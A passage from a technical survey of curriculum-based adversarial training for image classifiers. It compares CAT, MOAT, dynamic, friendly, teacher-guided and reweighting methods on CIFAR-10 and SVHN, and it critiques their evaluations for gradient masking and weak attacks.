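| Curriculum | 41.09% | 41.40% | 0.00% | 0.01% |
| Curriculum, with rounding | 62.78% | 61.25% | 62.39% | 67.79% |
| Mixing | 38.69% | 33.82% | 32.65% | 29.03% |
| Mixing, with rounding | 39.90% | 35.33% | 72.67% | 41.88% |
| Curriculum and mixing | 2.85% | 1.20% | 0.43% | 0.25% |
| Curriculum, mixing and rounding (CAT) | 65.93% | 69.27% | 75.66% | 74.58% |

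Without rounding, the curriculum did worse than plain adversarial training in all four columns, and adding mixing left almost no robustness. With rounding, the curriculum with and without mixing gave the best results in the table. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-50, rounding added less than one point to plain training, 22 points to the curriculum and 63 points to the curriculum with mixing. The gain over plain training therefore appears only when a network trained with the curriculum is tested with rounded inputs.

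The networks trained with mixing but no curriculum are nearly a control for the effect of ordering, because they saw weak and strong attacks together from the start. Cai and colleagues concluded that the curriculum matters because full CAT beat mixing with rounding by a wide margin in most cases. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-50, the margin was 26 points. Without rounding, though, the unordered version was ahead by 36 points in the same comparison. On SVHN with ResNet-50, the unordered version with rounding was only three points behind full CAT. Ordering the attacks did change the network, but whether the change looks like an improvement depends on the rounding.

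A second set of measurements helps to explain the pattern. Cai and colleagues also reported accuracy under only the attacks that the curriculum uses, which for CIFAR-10 means PGD(0) to PGD(7). For ResNet-50 without rounding:

| Training method | Attacks up to PGD(7) | All attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 45.78% | 45.39% |
| Curriculum | 67.48% | 41.09% |
| Curriculum and mixing | 73.36% | 2.85% |

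The plain model lost almost no accuracy under stronger attacks. The model with both curriculum and mixing scored far higher on the attacks it had trained on but failed against nearly all others. Its 73.36% accuracy measured resistance to only seven particular ways of searching for a perturbation. Many adversarial examples remained within the budget, and PGD with more steps or the Carlini and Wagner attack found them.

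Lesson 1 may be part of the problem. PGD(1) in CAT is FGSM with a full-sized step and no random start, and Wong and colleagues got 0.00% robust accuracy when they trained this way. Mixing then keeps FGSM examples in every later batch. This explanation is a guess, because Cai and colleagues did not test a curriculum without lesson 1.

### Forgetting the weaker attacks

The SVHN experiment that motivated batch mixing used a ResNet-50 and the basic curriculum. By the end of lesson 7, the network classified almost 100% of images correctly under PGD(6) and PGD(7). By lesson 9, its accuracy under PGD(6) had dropped below 10%, and its accuracy under PGD(7) had collapsed similarly. Cai and colleagues called this catastrophic forgetting.

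Mixing solved this problem. At the end of the SVHN curriculum, the version of ResNet-50 with mixing withstood all the attacks up to PGD(10) on 79.02% of images, compared with 10.72% for the basic version.

A likely explanation for the forgetting is that in each lesson the network learned to cope with the patterns that one version of PGD produces. If more steps simply made the attack stronger, learning to withstand PGD(9) should also have protected the network against PGD(6), because all the lessons share one perturbation budget and a network that resists the worst perturbation within it also resists every other. The near-perfect scores support this explanation, since they are higher than the 95.66% that an ordinarily trained ResNet-50 achieved on clean SVHN test images. When a network does better on attacked images than on clean ones, the attack has probably left a trace that reveals the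 right answer.

Something similar happened with plain adversarial training on SVHN. One DenseNet-161 trained against PGD(10) scored 88% under that attack, 9% under PGD(50) and 5% under PGD(100). Cai and colleagues therefore used earlier weights for their baseline, chosen by worst-case accuracy on validation images. So the curriculum is not the only cause of this failure, and the version of PGD they used is worth examining.

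### More steps also means smaller steps

Cai and colleagues started from the original image and set the step size to ε/k, so that k steps add up to exactly ε. With ε = 8/255, PGD(1) takes one step of 8/255, and PGD(7) takes seven steps of about 1.14/255. Mądry and colleagues instead started from a random point and took steps of 2/255.

For the two-input classifier with weights (2, −1) and a budget of 0.4, adding attack steps makes no difference. PGD(1) moves (0.6, 0.2) to (0.2, 0.6) in one step. PGD(4) reaches the same point in four steps of 0.1, because the gradient is the same everywhere. All the lessons after lesson 0 would therefore be identical. More steps change the attack only where the loss curves, so a lesson's difficulty depends on the shape of the current network's loss.

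Where the loss does curve, the attack has no extra steps to make up for one in the wrong direction. Suppose the gradient for one pixel value points the wrong way at the first of seven steps and the right way afterwards. The value ends 6 − 1 = 5 steps from where it began, or about 5.7/255, which is short of the 8/255 budget. With steps of 2/255, the remaining six steps could still move the value to the edge of the budget.

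Raising k in CAT can therefore shorten the perturbation as well as refine the search. This side effect matters because Andriushchenko and Flammarion argued that perturbation length plays a role in catastrophic overfitting. A cleaner experiment would change only the number of steps and keep the step size fixed, or at least give every attack the same room for correction.

*On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training* (2021, first released in 2019) criticises the step count for a different reason. With more steps, PGD may overshoot and end at a weaker perturbation. This can happen with a fixed step size, while the ε/k rule makes it less likely but risks falling short instead. In the paper's experiments, PGD with a given number of steps produced some examples close to the worst case and others far from it. A lesson defined by its step count therefore mixes easy and hard examples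 under either step-size rule.

### Did the attacks take the rounding into account?

A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves its rounded value the same, so the gradient through the rounding step is zero almost everywhere. An attack that follows this gradient gets no direction for changing the image, which is a textbook case of gradient masking. An attack that ignores the rounding does get a direction, but it searches for weaknesses in a network that receives different inputs from the one under test.

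The CIFAR-10 results suggest that PGD found perturbations that fooled the unrounded network and that rounding then spoiled some of them. Vanishing gradients are a less likely explanation, because rounding should then have protected the plain models too, and it gave them less than one point. Rounding turns a shift of 4/255 into a jump of a whole level for about one pixel value in four and removes it for the rest. This evidently spoiled many of the adversarial examples for the curriculum models but few of those for the plain models.

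An adapted attack would run the rounded image through the network, compute the gradient there and pass it back to the pixels as if the rounding were absent. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner used this approach to break several defences that contain operations with no useful gradient. The attack would also need steps large enough to move pixels from one level to another. PGD(100) at 8/255 changes each pixel value by only 0.08/255 per step, so the rounded image barely changes between steps.

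None of the attacks that Cai and colleagues list is adapted in this way, although they knew that others had easily broken defences that used only rounding. They also included black-box attacks, which can get round masked gradients by using adversarial examples made on another network. They used these attacks to show the weakness of a rival SVHN defence, which had 94.77% accuracy against attacks with access to its weights but at most 48.67% against black-box attacks.

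But adversarial examples made on another network are a weak substitute for an attack adapted to the model being tested. In *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, a plain adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network had 40.02% accuracy under PGD(20) on its own gradients and 65.60% when the examples came from another network. CAT's scores of 65.93% and 69.27% are close to 65.60%. The networks differ, so this proves nothing about CAT, but the scores are consistent with the rounding having disabled the stronger attacks, so that only the black-box ones still worked. Because of that possibility, the 23-point gain is best treated as unconfirmed.

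### Later tests of the curriculum

Two later groups trained networks with an increasing number of PGD steps and compared them with plain adversarial training. In the first, *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, the baseline is a curriculum of this kind, without any mention of rounding. An eight-layer CIFAR-10 network gave these results at 8/255, where C&W is a version of the Carlini and Wagner attack:

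| Training method | Clean | FGSM | PGD(20) | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 66.31% | 48.65% | 40.02% | 36.33% |
| Curriculum | 72.40% | 50.47% | 40.12% | 35.77% |

The curriculum improved clean accuracy by six points and did slightly better under the weakest attack, but showed no clear gain under the stronger ones. On a much larger network, it scored 46.06% under PGD(20) and 42.28% under C&W, against 45.8% and 46.8% for plain training. Its clean accuracy on that network was 77.43%, ten points lower than with plain training. The plain scores for clean images, FGSM and PGD(20) were taken from Mądry and colleagues' published results, so differences in training may account for part of the gap.

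The paper also reports that curriculum training beat plain training under black-box PGD(20) attacks, with 71.13% accuracy to 65.60%, and takes this as evidence that weak attacks early in training improve robustness. But the curriculum network's 5.5-point lead is slightly smaller than its lead on clean images, and the black-box attacks barely lowered either network's accuracy.

*Ignition Phase* (Wang, Liu et al., 2025) compares CAT with plain adversarial training while testing a method that starts with a period of standard training. On CIFAR-10, CAT had higher clean accuracy (73.02% against 71.03%) but lower robust accuracy at 8/255 under AutoAttack (34.61% against 35.70%), which did not exist when CAT was published in 2018. Under PGD(20), CAT scored 40.65% and plain adversarial training 41.01%. The gap was wider under PGD(100), at 29.20% against 32.02%, but that test used a budget of 10/255,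 so the extra gap may be due to the larger perturbations as much as the longer attack.

Their account of CAT covers the lessons, the patience rule and the return to the best weights, but not quantization or batch mixing. The comparison therefore seems to concern the basic curriculum, which also did worse than plain training in the 2018 ablation. Even that is somewhat uncertain, because the introduction says CAT gradually increases the size of the perturbation, while the appendix says it increases attack strength.

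The differences in these experiments are also small. Plain adversarial training on CIFAR-10 appears in three of the paper's tables, with clean accuracy between 69.63% and 71.03% and AutoAttack accuracy between 35.70% and 36.25%. These AutoAttack accuracies are well below the 44.04% that Croce and Hein measured for the model of Mądry and colleagues. A one-point deficit at this level is hard to reconcile with a large benefit from the curriculum, though it does not establish that the curriculum harms robustness.

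Bai and colleagues wrote that curriculum methods improve clean accuracy while preserving robustness. For the step-count curriculum, the small-network results and the 2025 comparison are consistent with this, but the large-network results are not. Neither group tested full CAT, including its rounding, against an attack adapted to it.

### Alternating between clean, single-step and multi-step examples

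CAT moves from weak attacks to strong ones only once. In *Multi-stage Optimization based Adversarial Training*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2021) proposed MOAT, which repeatedly returns to the easy examples. They wanted to avoid catastrophic overfitting while using little more computation than single-step training. In their experiments on CIFAR-10, a network trained with FGSM lost its robustness at epoch 19, while one trained with PGD(2) kept it throughout. Because a second attack step was enough to prevent the collapse, they reasoned that a network might need multi-step examples only some of the time.

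MOAT changes the training examples every epoch, in a cycle of three:

1. Clean images, blended in pairs along with their labels. This technique, called mixup, usually improves accuracy on new images.
2. Single-step adversarial examples, with a random start and a step of 1.25ε.
3. Multi-step adversarial examples from PGD(K), also with a random start.

The cycle then restarts from the current weights, and the last epoch of training always uses a multi-step attack. The step size in the third stage is ε/4 or ε/K, whichever is larger. When K is above 4, the steps total more than ε, so the attack has room to correct a wrong step, unlike CAT's attack.

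Training compute can be measured by counting passes through the network. An epoch takes one pass per image on clean data, two with a single-step attack and K + 1 with PGD(K), so the average over a cycle is (1 + 2 + K + 1)/3 passes per image. This is 2 when K = 2, the same as FGSM training, and 3 when K = 5, the same as training with PGD(2). Training with PGD(7) requires 8 passes.

A variant called IMOAT also raises K during training, in three equal phases. In one version K goes from 1 to 2 to 3, and in another from 2 to 5 to 8. The table shows results for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 for 60 epochs, with a budget of 8/255 and a learning rate that rises and then falls.

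| Training method | Clean | AutoAttack | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 93.22% | 0.00% | 121 |
| FGSM with random start | 78.58% | 0.00% | 123 |
| PGD(2) | 87.72% | 41.87% | 179 |
| PGD(7) | 84.76% | 46.88% | 464 |
| MOAT, K = 2 | 87.33% | 41.36% | 123 |
| IMOAT, K = 1, 2, 3 | 87.38% | 42.37% | 123 |
| MOAT, K = 5 | 86.23% | 43.71% | 182 |
| IMOAT, K = 2, 5, 8 | 84.79% | 45.68% | 183 |

MOAT with K = 2 took as long as FGSM training and did not collapse. The slowest version of IMOAT came within about a point of PGD(7) in 40% of the time. On CIFAR-100, IMOAT scored 23.28% and PGD(7) scored 23.40%. These time savings are useful, and the results were measured with AutoAttack, without any rounding that might have misled it.

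FGSM with a random start scored zero, but Wong and colleagues, who proposed the method, trained for far fewer epochs. They also suggested running PGD on a batch of training images to detect the collapse and stop training in time. With that precaution, the method stays reasonably robust. GradAlign, a penalty that Andriushchenko and Flammarion designed to keep the loss close to linear around each image, also avoided the collapse and reached 42.25%, but it took 293 minutes.

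The learning rate schedule mattered more than the stages did. When Wang, Song and colleagues trained for 200 epochs and cut the learning rate in steps, accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 46.88% to 37.89% for PGD(7) and from 45.68% to 36.19% for the best version of IMOAT. Robust overfitting during the longer run is a likely cause.

Some of MOAT's advantage comes from the images blended with mixup. When the clean stage used the original images, robust accuracy was lower on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Wang, Song and colleagues take this as support for their idea that a network with better clean accuracy produces more useful adversarial examples in the later stages. But mixup is also a form of data augmentation and could have helped even without staged training.

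The comparison between MOAT and IMOAT gives better evidence about order than anything in the CAT experiments. MOAT with K = 5 and IMOAT with K = 2, 5, 8 use the same three stages, have the same average K and cost the same, and they differ in whether K rises. Here are their AutoAttack scores, along with those for the cheaper pair:

| Dataset and learning rate | K = 2 throughout | K = 1, 2, 3 | K = 5 throughout | K = 2, 5, 8 |
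|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 60 epochs | 41.36% | 42.37% | 43.71% | 45.68% |
| CIFAR-10, 200 epochs | 32.57% | 32.72% | 35.53% | 36.19% |
| CIFAR-100, 60 epochs | 20.34% | 20.91% | 21.69% | 23.28% |
| CIFAR-100, 200 epochs | 14.44% | 14.06% | 15.07% | 15.72% |

Raising K helped in seven of the eight comparisons, by two points at most. The gain was greatest in the short runs with the larger values of K, but clean accuracy there fell by more than a point. The benefit may come from finishing with a strong attack, regardless of whether weaker ones came first. However, Wang, Song and colleagues found that IMOAT with K = 2, 5, 8 beat MOAT with K = 8 throughout, despite using less computation, which suggests that the weaker early attacks help. They did not run the phases in reverse or shuffle the values of K across the epochs, so the size of the ordering effect remains uncertain.

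## Letting a model decide how hard the attack should be

CAT adds attack steps as training goes on, but the same number of steps can produce a nearly worst-case perturbation of one image and a weak perturbation of another. Several later methods use a model to measure difficulty instead. Dynamic adversarial training estimates how close each attack has come to its maximum, friendly adversarial training stops an attack soon after it succeeds, and a teacher-guided curriculum measures difficulty with a second network. Geometry-aware reweighting aims for the opposite, concentrating training on the images that are easiest to attack.

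### Measuring how close an attack is to its maximum

Dynamic adversarial training comes from *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*. Its difficulty measure is the first-order stationary condition, or FOSC, which estimates how much further the loss could rise within the budget. Let x₀ be the original image, x the attacked one, δ = x − x₀ the perturbation and g the gradient of the loss at x. Moving from x to another image z changes the loss by roughly the inner product (z − x)·g. FOSC is the largest such change that the budget allows:

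c(x) = max over z of (z − x)·g, where ‖z − x₀‖∞ ≤ ε

Since z − x equals (z − x₀) − δ, the product splits into (z − x₀)·g and −δ·g. The second part is fixed. The first is largest when every pixel value moves by the full ε in the direction of its own gradient, which gives ε times the sum of the gradient's absolute values. That sum is the L1 norm, so

c(x) = ε‖g‖₁ − δ·g

Suppose ε = 0.1 and the gradient is (3, −1). The L1 norm is 4, so the first term is 0.4. For the perturbation (0.1, 0), the inner product is 0.3 and FOSC is 0.1, because the attack could still increase the loss by lowering the second value. For (0.1, −0.1), the inner product is 0.4 and FOSC is 0, so another gradient step would achieve nothing.

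FOSC is never negative, and a lower value usually means a stronger attack. The researchers attacked CIFAR-10 test images with PGD(10) and sorted the results into 20 groups by FOSC. The network's accuracy was lowest in the groups with the lowest FOSC. They also followed 20 images through the attack. FOSC fell towards zero for all of them, while the loss levelled off at very different values, so the loss alone is not enough to tell whether an attack has finished.

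However, FOSC is also zero wherever the gradient vanishes, as it can in an overconfident network. A low value shows that gradient steps have stopped helping, but the attack may not have found the worst perturbation, so FOSC cannot rule out gradient masking.

### A threshold that falls during training

The case for weak early attacks began with the observation that, in ordinary adversarial training, FOSC was much lower at epoch 10 than at epochs 60 and 100. The researchers concluded that PGD easily finds perturbations that nearly maximize the loss at first, and that the network overfits to them. But FOSC also shrinks along with the gradient, so the low early values may instead mean that a barely trained network responds little to changes in its input.

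They tested their explanation by replacing PGD with FGSM for the first 20 of 120 epochs. The final network was more robust, and the later PGD attacks came closer to their maximum. This suggests that strong attacks early in training can do harm. But the experiment had no run with the 20 FGSM epochs at the end or scattered through training, so the gain may have come from including some weaker attacks rather than from putting them first. The experiment also predates the work of Rice and colleagues on robust overfitting, and some of the difference at the end of training could be because one network overfitted less.

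Dynamic adversarial training turns this idea into a schedule. At epoch t, an attack on an image stops once its FOSC falls below

c_t = max(c_max − t · c_max/T′, 0)

For CIFAR-10, c_max was 0.5 and T′ was 100, so the threshold starts at 0.5, falls to 0.25 at epoch 50 and 0.1 at epoch 80, and reaches zero at epoch 100. Practically every image therefore receives the full ten PGD steps for the last 20 epochs. The budget stays at 8/255 throughout. The current network determines how many steps each image needs, but people set the threshold's schedule in advance.

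The paper also contains a convergence theorem. Over T updates, the average squared gradient of the worst-case loss is at most

4σ√(LΔ/T) + 2L_θx²δ/μ

δ is the largest FOSC at which an attack may stop. The other symbols are the noise in the updates (σ), the smoothness of the loss (L and L_θx), how far the starting loss is from its minimum (Δ) and how sharply the loss peaks within the budget (μ). Longer training shrinks the first term but not the second, which disappears only as δ approaches zero. The theorem thus supports accurate attacks and gives no reason to expect weak early ones to help. It also assumes that the loss has a single, well-curved peak around each image, which is a lot to assume of a neural network.

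The table shows the CIFAR-10 results at 8/255, for an eight-layer network and a much larger one:

| Network and training method | Clean | FGSM | PGD(20) | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, plain adversarial training | 66.31% | 48.65% | 40.02% | 36.33% |
| Small, dynamic | 72.17% | 52.81% | 42.40% | 37.26% |
| Large, plain adversarial training | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% | 46.8% |
| Large, dynamic | 85.03% | 63.53% | 48.70% | 47.27% |

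On both networks, the gain is largest under FGSM, the weakest attack, and less than one point under C&W. The large plain network is again the published one from Mądry and colleagues, so only the small networks were compared within one set of experiments. The evaluation does not include AutoAttack, which did not yet exist.

FOSC seems to be a better guide than the step count. On the small network, dynamic training and the step-count curriculum had almost the same clean accuracy, but dynamic training was 2.3 points ahead under PGD(20) and 1.5 under C&W. The benefit over plain training tended to shrink when the researchers trained and tested with a budget of 2/255. They expected this, because the loss has a simpler shape within a small budget and even a basic attack comes close to the maximum.

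### Stopping soon after the attack succeeds

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger*, wanted a curriculum without a fixed schedule. Their friendly adversarial training replaces the most damaging perturbation with a milder one. Among the perturbations that make the network misclassify the input by a margin ρ, it seeks the one with the lowest loss. If no perturbation causes a misclassification, it uses the one with the highest loss, as plain adversarial training does.

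They argue that robust accuracy depends on whether an attack succeeds, not on how confident the network is in its wrong answer. An image just across the decision boundary counts as an error. Pushing it further can place it among the ordinary images of another class, which makes both classes harder to learn. In a small network trained on two CIFAR-10 classes, PGD(20) examples of the two classes overlapped heavily in the seventh layer's outputs, while the milder examples stayed largely apart.

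In practice, Zhang and colleagues approximate this search by stopping PGD early. They set a maximum of K steps and allow τ further steps after the network first makes an error:

1. Start from the original image.
2. If the network misclassifies the current image and τ is zero, stop. If it misclassifies the image and τ is above zero, reduce τ by one.
3. Take one PGD step and project the result back into the budget.
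4. Return to step 2 until the attack stops or has taken K steps.

With τ = K, this is ordinary PGD(K). With τ = 0, an image that the network already misclassifies receives no perturbation. So early in training, when the network still misclassifies many clean images, friendly training with τ = 0 includes a good deal of standard training.

The two-input classifier with weights (2, −1) shows why difficulty rises automatically. Suppose the budget is 0.6, the step size is 0.1 and K = 6. Each step lowers the score by 0.3, and the classifier makes an error when the score drops below zero. If training raises the clean score by adding a constant, the attacks change as follows:

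| Clean score | Steps taken with τ = 0 | Score after friendly attack | Score after PGD(6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 4 | −0.2 | −0.8 |
| 1.6 | 6 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| 1.9 | 6 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

As the classifier gets better at resisting the attack, the friendly version needs more steps to cause an error. Once the classifier withstands the whole budget, the two attacks are identical. Zhang and colleagues saw this trend in three networks, where the average number of attack steps rose during training and jumped slightly at each cut in the learning rate. Stopping the attack early also saves computation, mostly at the start of training.

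But even in the last epoch, the attack is weaker on every image that the network gets wrong, so full-strength attacks reach only the images that the network can already defend. Any improvement in clean accuracy could therefore come from milder training overall, regardless of its order. The experiments with τ are consistent with this. Clean accuracy fell steadily as τ increased, while robust accuracy rose at first and then levelled off at around τ = 2.

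### How robust is friendly training?

On CIFAR-10, with a large network and all tests at 8/255, friendly training gave these results:

| Training method | Training budget | Clean | PGD(20) | PGD(100) | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 8/255 | 87.30% | 45.80% | not given | 46.80% |
| Friendly | 8/255 | 89.34% | 46.13% | 45.31% | 46.82% |
| Friendly | 16/255 | 87.00% | 49.86% | 49.56% | 48.65% |

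At the same training budget, friendly training improved clean accuracy by two points and hardly changed robust accuracy. The larger gains in robust accuracy in the last row came from doubling the training budget, which also erased the gain in clean accuracy. In tests on a smaller network, the robust accuracy of plain adversarial training dropped sharply when the CIFAR-10 training budget exceeded about 15/255, while friendly training continued to work.

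Zhang and colleagues also applied early stopping to TRADES. With the penalty coefficient at 6, clean accuracy rose from 84.92% to 86.60%, while accuracy fell from 56.61% to 55.98% under PGD(20) and from 54.47% to 54.29% under C&W. This is useful, but it resembles the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy that the TRADES coefficient already controls.

A later comparison in *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* (2020), by some of the same researchers, is less favourable. It covers both the final weights and the best ones saved during training. The strongest attack used, PGD+, has five random starts with 40 steps each.

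| Weights and training method | Clean | PGD(20) | PGD+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final, plain | 86.62% | 46.73% | 46.08% |
| Final, friendly | 88.18% | 46.79% | 45.80% |
| Best, plain | 86.92% | 51.96% | 51.28% |
| Best, friendly | 89.16% | 51.24% | 46.14% |

With the final weights, friendly training appears to lose almost no robustness. With the best weights, it is only 0.7 points behind under PGD(20) but 5.1 points behind under PGD+. The 2020 paper that introduced the method compared only final weights. By the end of training, the plain network had lost about five points to robust overfitting, which hid the robustness lost by using milder attacks. With early stopping, friendly training seems to gain two points of clean accuracy but lose five points of robustness.

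### Following a teacher's saliency maps

Both methods so far use the network being trained to judge difficulty. *Get Fooled for the Right Reason* (Sarkar, Gali and colleagues, 2021) instead uses saliency maps from a teacher already adversarially trained with PGD(7). These maps show how strongly each pixel affects the score for the correct class. Robust networks tend to have saliency maps that follow the outline of the object, so Sarkar and colleagues hoped to make a student robust by teaching it to produce similar maps.

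Training has two phases. In the first, which lasts 100 epochs on CIFAR-10, the student learns to classify clean images and to match the teacher's saliency maps. One loss term penalises the squared difference between the maps. Another comes from a discriminator, a separate network trained to distinguish the student's maps from the teacher's.

The second phase adds a curriculum. For each image, the training program keeps the most important 90% of pixels in the teacher's map and sets the rest to zero. It then trains the student so that the gradient of the student's loss matches this reduced map. The share of pixels kept follows a schedule set by hand, falling to 80% after 15 epochs and eventually to 50%. The aim is a network that an attacker can fool only by altering the most distinctive parts of the object.

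The student never trains on adversarial examples, so this is not adversarial training. It shapes the gradients that attacks use, which creates an obvious risk of gradient masking. An earlier method that also shaped input gradients, called JARN, had an accuracy of 15.50% under PGD(20) and 0.26% under AutoAttack. Results under AutoAttack are therefore essential here, and Sarkar and colleagues reported them for CIFAR-10:

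| Training method | Clean | PGD(20) | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 87.25% | 45.90% | 44.04% |
| TRADES | 84.92% | 56.61% | 53.08% |
| Adversarial weight perturbation | 85.57% | 58.14% | 54.04% |
| Teacher-guided curriculum | 90.63% | 59.59% | 54.71% |

Adversarial weight perturbation attacks the network's weights as well as its inputs during training. Its result and the TRADES result come from a slightly larger network. The same comparison lists friendly training at 49.86% under PGD(20) and 53.51% under AutoAttack. These two figures probably belong to different networks, because a single network is unlikely to do better under AutoAttack, the stronger test.

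The teacher-guided network lost about five points between PGD(20) and AutoAttack, so PGD overestimated its robustness, but the drop was much smaller than JARN's collapse. Under AutoAttack, it still beat plain adversarial training, the method that produced its teacher, by more than ten points. This result is surprising for a student that never saw an adversarial example, and it needs independent replication. The reported tests on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, a larger collection with more varied photographs, did not include AutoAttack.

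Sarkar and colleagues also tested the curriculum separately by keeping the top 50% of pixels throughout the second phase:

| CIFAR-10 training | Clean | PGD(20) |
|---|---|---|
| First phase only | 88.7% | 47.03% |
| Second phase at 50% throughout | 89.5% | 57.93% |
| Second phase narrowing to 50% | 90.6% | 59.59% |

The second phase added 12.6 points of robust accuracy, but the fixed run, which had no narrowing, added 10.9. The curriculum therefore accounts for at most 1.7 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.8 points in the same comparison on CIFAR-100. Part of these gains could come from a difference in training length, since the paper does not state whether the fixed run lasted as long as the five narrowing stages combined.

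The choice of teacher mattered far more. A teacher trained adversarially on TinyImageNet and then fine-tuned in the ordinary way on CIFAR-10 produced a student with only 46.60% accuracy under PGD(20). This weakens the claim that the method takes little compute. The student trained in 6 hours, compared with 30 for plain adversarial training, but someone without a suitable robust teacher would have to train one first.

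Starting the second phase from an adversarially trained network also worked badly, giving 51.10% accuracy under PGD(20) instead of 59.59%. The first phase therefore provides something that robust starting weights do not, although it improved robustness only slightly by itself.

### Giving vulnerable images more weight

Adversarial training protects some images much less than others. *Vulnerability-Aware Instance Reweighting For Adversarial Training* (Fakorede, Nirala and colleagues, 2023) cites a CIFAR-10 example in which a standard network classified about 89% of cats and 96% of ships correctly. After adversarial training, the same type of network had a robust accuracy of about 17% on cats and 59% on ships. Friendly training weakens the attack on such vulnerable images. Geometry-aware reweighting (GAIRAT) keeps the attack at full strength and gives these images more weight.

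The two methods rely on nearly the same measurement. GAIRAT counts the steps κ that PGD needs before the network makes an error, as an estimate of the image's distance from the decision boundary. With K steps in all, the weight of an image is

w = (1 + tanh(λ + 5(1 − 2κ/K)))/2

The training program then divides each weight by the sum of the weights in the batch. For K = 10 and λ = −1, the setting that Fakorede and colleagues give, four images would receive these weights:

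| Steps until the first error | Weight | Share of the batch |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 65.9% |
| 4 | 0.500 | 32.9% |
| 6 | 0.018 | 1.2% |
| 10 (no error) | 0.000006 | 0.0004% |

In GAIRAT, images that withstand the whole attack have almost no influence on training. Self-paced learning does the reverse, leaving out the examples with the highest loss. GAIRAT does have one gentle stage, a burn-in period in which all images count equally because the network's early decision boundary gives little information about them. In the ResNet-18 experiments, this period lasted for the first 30 of 100 epochs.

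GAIRAT was meant to reserve capacity for images near the boundary, because even networks that easily memorise clean images could not fit all their adversarial examples within 100 epochs. The researchers also attributed robust overfitting to the growing majority of well-defended images, which outweigh the vulnerable ones late in training. Reweighting reduced robust overfitting in their tests. With the best weights of a large network, GAIRAT scored 57.81% under PGD(20) and 55.61% under PGD+, about six and four points above plain adversarial training, respectively, while clean accuracy fell by only 1.2 points.

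### The gain disappears under other attacks

Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, modified PGD slightly by multiplying the network's output scores by 10 while computing the attack. This scaling does not affect the predicted classes. In the table, the figures for unscaled scores come from the original papers, and the others come from Hitaj and colleagues' tests.

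| Training method | PGD(20) | PGD(20), scores × 10 | PGD+ | PGD+, scores × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 46.73% | 52.61% | 46.08% | 49.96% |
| Friendly | 46.79% | 68.63% | 45.80% | 69.30% |
| GAIRAT | 53.76% | 43.89% | 50.32% | 43.27% |

Scaling weakened the attack on the plain and friendly networks but lowered GAIRAT's accuracy under PGD(20) by about ten points. Comparing each network's worst result, GAIRAT was nearly three points less robust than plain adversarial training. Adding steps had not exposed this weakness, since even PGD(200) with very small steps barely reduced GAIRAT's accuracy. Hitaj and colleagues attributed the problem to a subtle form of gradient masking.

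A likely mechanism is that GAIRAT's output scores lie close together. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss pushes the image towards all the wrong classes at once, in proportion to their probabilities. If two wrong classes have scores of 1/10 and 0, they get 52% and 48% of the push. Multiplying the scores by 10 changes the shares to 73% and 27%, so the attack concentrates on the class most likely to overtake the correct one. The C&W attack targets that class directly and exposed the same weakness. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Probabilistic Margins for Instance Reweighting in Adversarial Training*, found that GAIRAT was much less accurate than plain adversarial training under this attack.

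Hitaj and colleagues did not run AutoAttack. They noted that GAIRAT's developers had reported 59% accuracy under AutoAttack for a network trained with additional images, but expected the version trained only on CIFAR-10 to do worse. The GAIRAT paper acknowledges that the method cannot defend equally well against all attacks.

The problem may be the step count rather than the idea of favouring vulnerable images. Wang and colleagues describe an image that ordinary PGD failed to turn into an adversarial example in 50 steps. A version with momentum and an adjustable step size succeeded at about the 15th step, so GAIRAT would have treated a vulnerable image as safe. They also found vulnerable images among those that withstood all ten steps, which GAIRAT gives almost no weight.

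Wang and colleagues replaced the step count with a probability margin, which is the network's probability for the correct class minus its highest probability for a wrong one. When the network assigns an image 0.6 for "cat" and 0.4 for "dog", the margin is 0.2 if the image shows a cat and −0.2 if it shows a dog. Images with lower margins get more weight. The margin varies smoothly and depends only on the network's output, not on the path an attack took. They reported better results than rival methods under several attacks.

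Fakorede and colleagues disagreed. In their experiments, both GAIRAT and the margin-based method improved robustness against FGSM and PGD but reduced it against C&W and AutoAttack. Their own weights combine the network's lack of confidence in the clean image with how much its predictions change under attack. They also add a constant so that every image keeps some influence on training. They reported consistent gains over both earlier methods, including under AutoAttack. If those gains hold up, nearly discarding the well-defended images may have been part of GAIRAT's problem, though the new method also changes how difficulty is measured.

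## Why a gradual schedule might help: loss smoothing and distribution shift

Researchers have proposed two explanations for why using easier attacks early in training might make a network more robust. Sitawarin, Chakraborty and Wagner argued in *Improving Adversarial Robustness Through Progressive Hardening* (2020) that easier adversarial examples smooth the loss surface, which is the loss as a function of the network's weights. Shi and Liu argued in *A Closer Look at Curriculum Adversarial Training* (2024) that a gradual schedule keeps the training examples from changing too much between updates. Either explanation could apply to most of the methods described so far.

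### Why a large budget can produce a constant answer

The case for smoothing starts with the way adversarial training fails at large budgets. Liu, Salzmann and colleagues (2020), in *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training*, illustrate the problem with a single weight θ, a single input x = 1 and the loss log(1 + e^(θx)). Without an attacker, training lowers the loss by making θ more and more negative. An attacker with a budget of ε can move x anywhere between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. The worst input is 1 + ε when θ is positive and 1 − ε when θ is negative. Close to θ = 0, the slope of the loss is half the worst input:

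| Budget | Slope just below θ = 0 | Slope just above θ = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 1.2 | −0.1 | 1.1 |

At a budget of 0.6, the loss has a kink at zero but slopes the same way on both sides, so training can move the weight θ past zero to negative values. At 1.2, the loss rises on both sides of zero and the best weight is exactly zero, which makes the classifier ignore its input and give the same answer every time.

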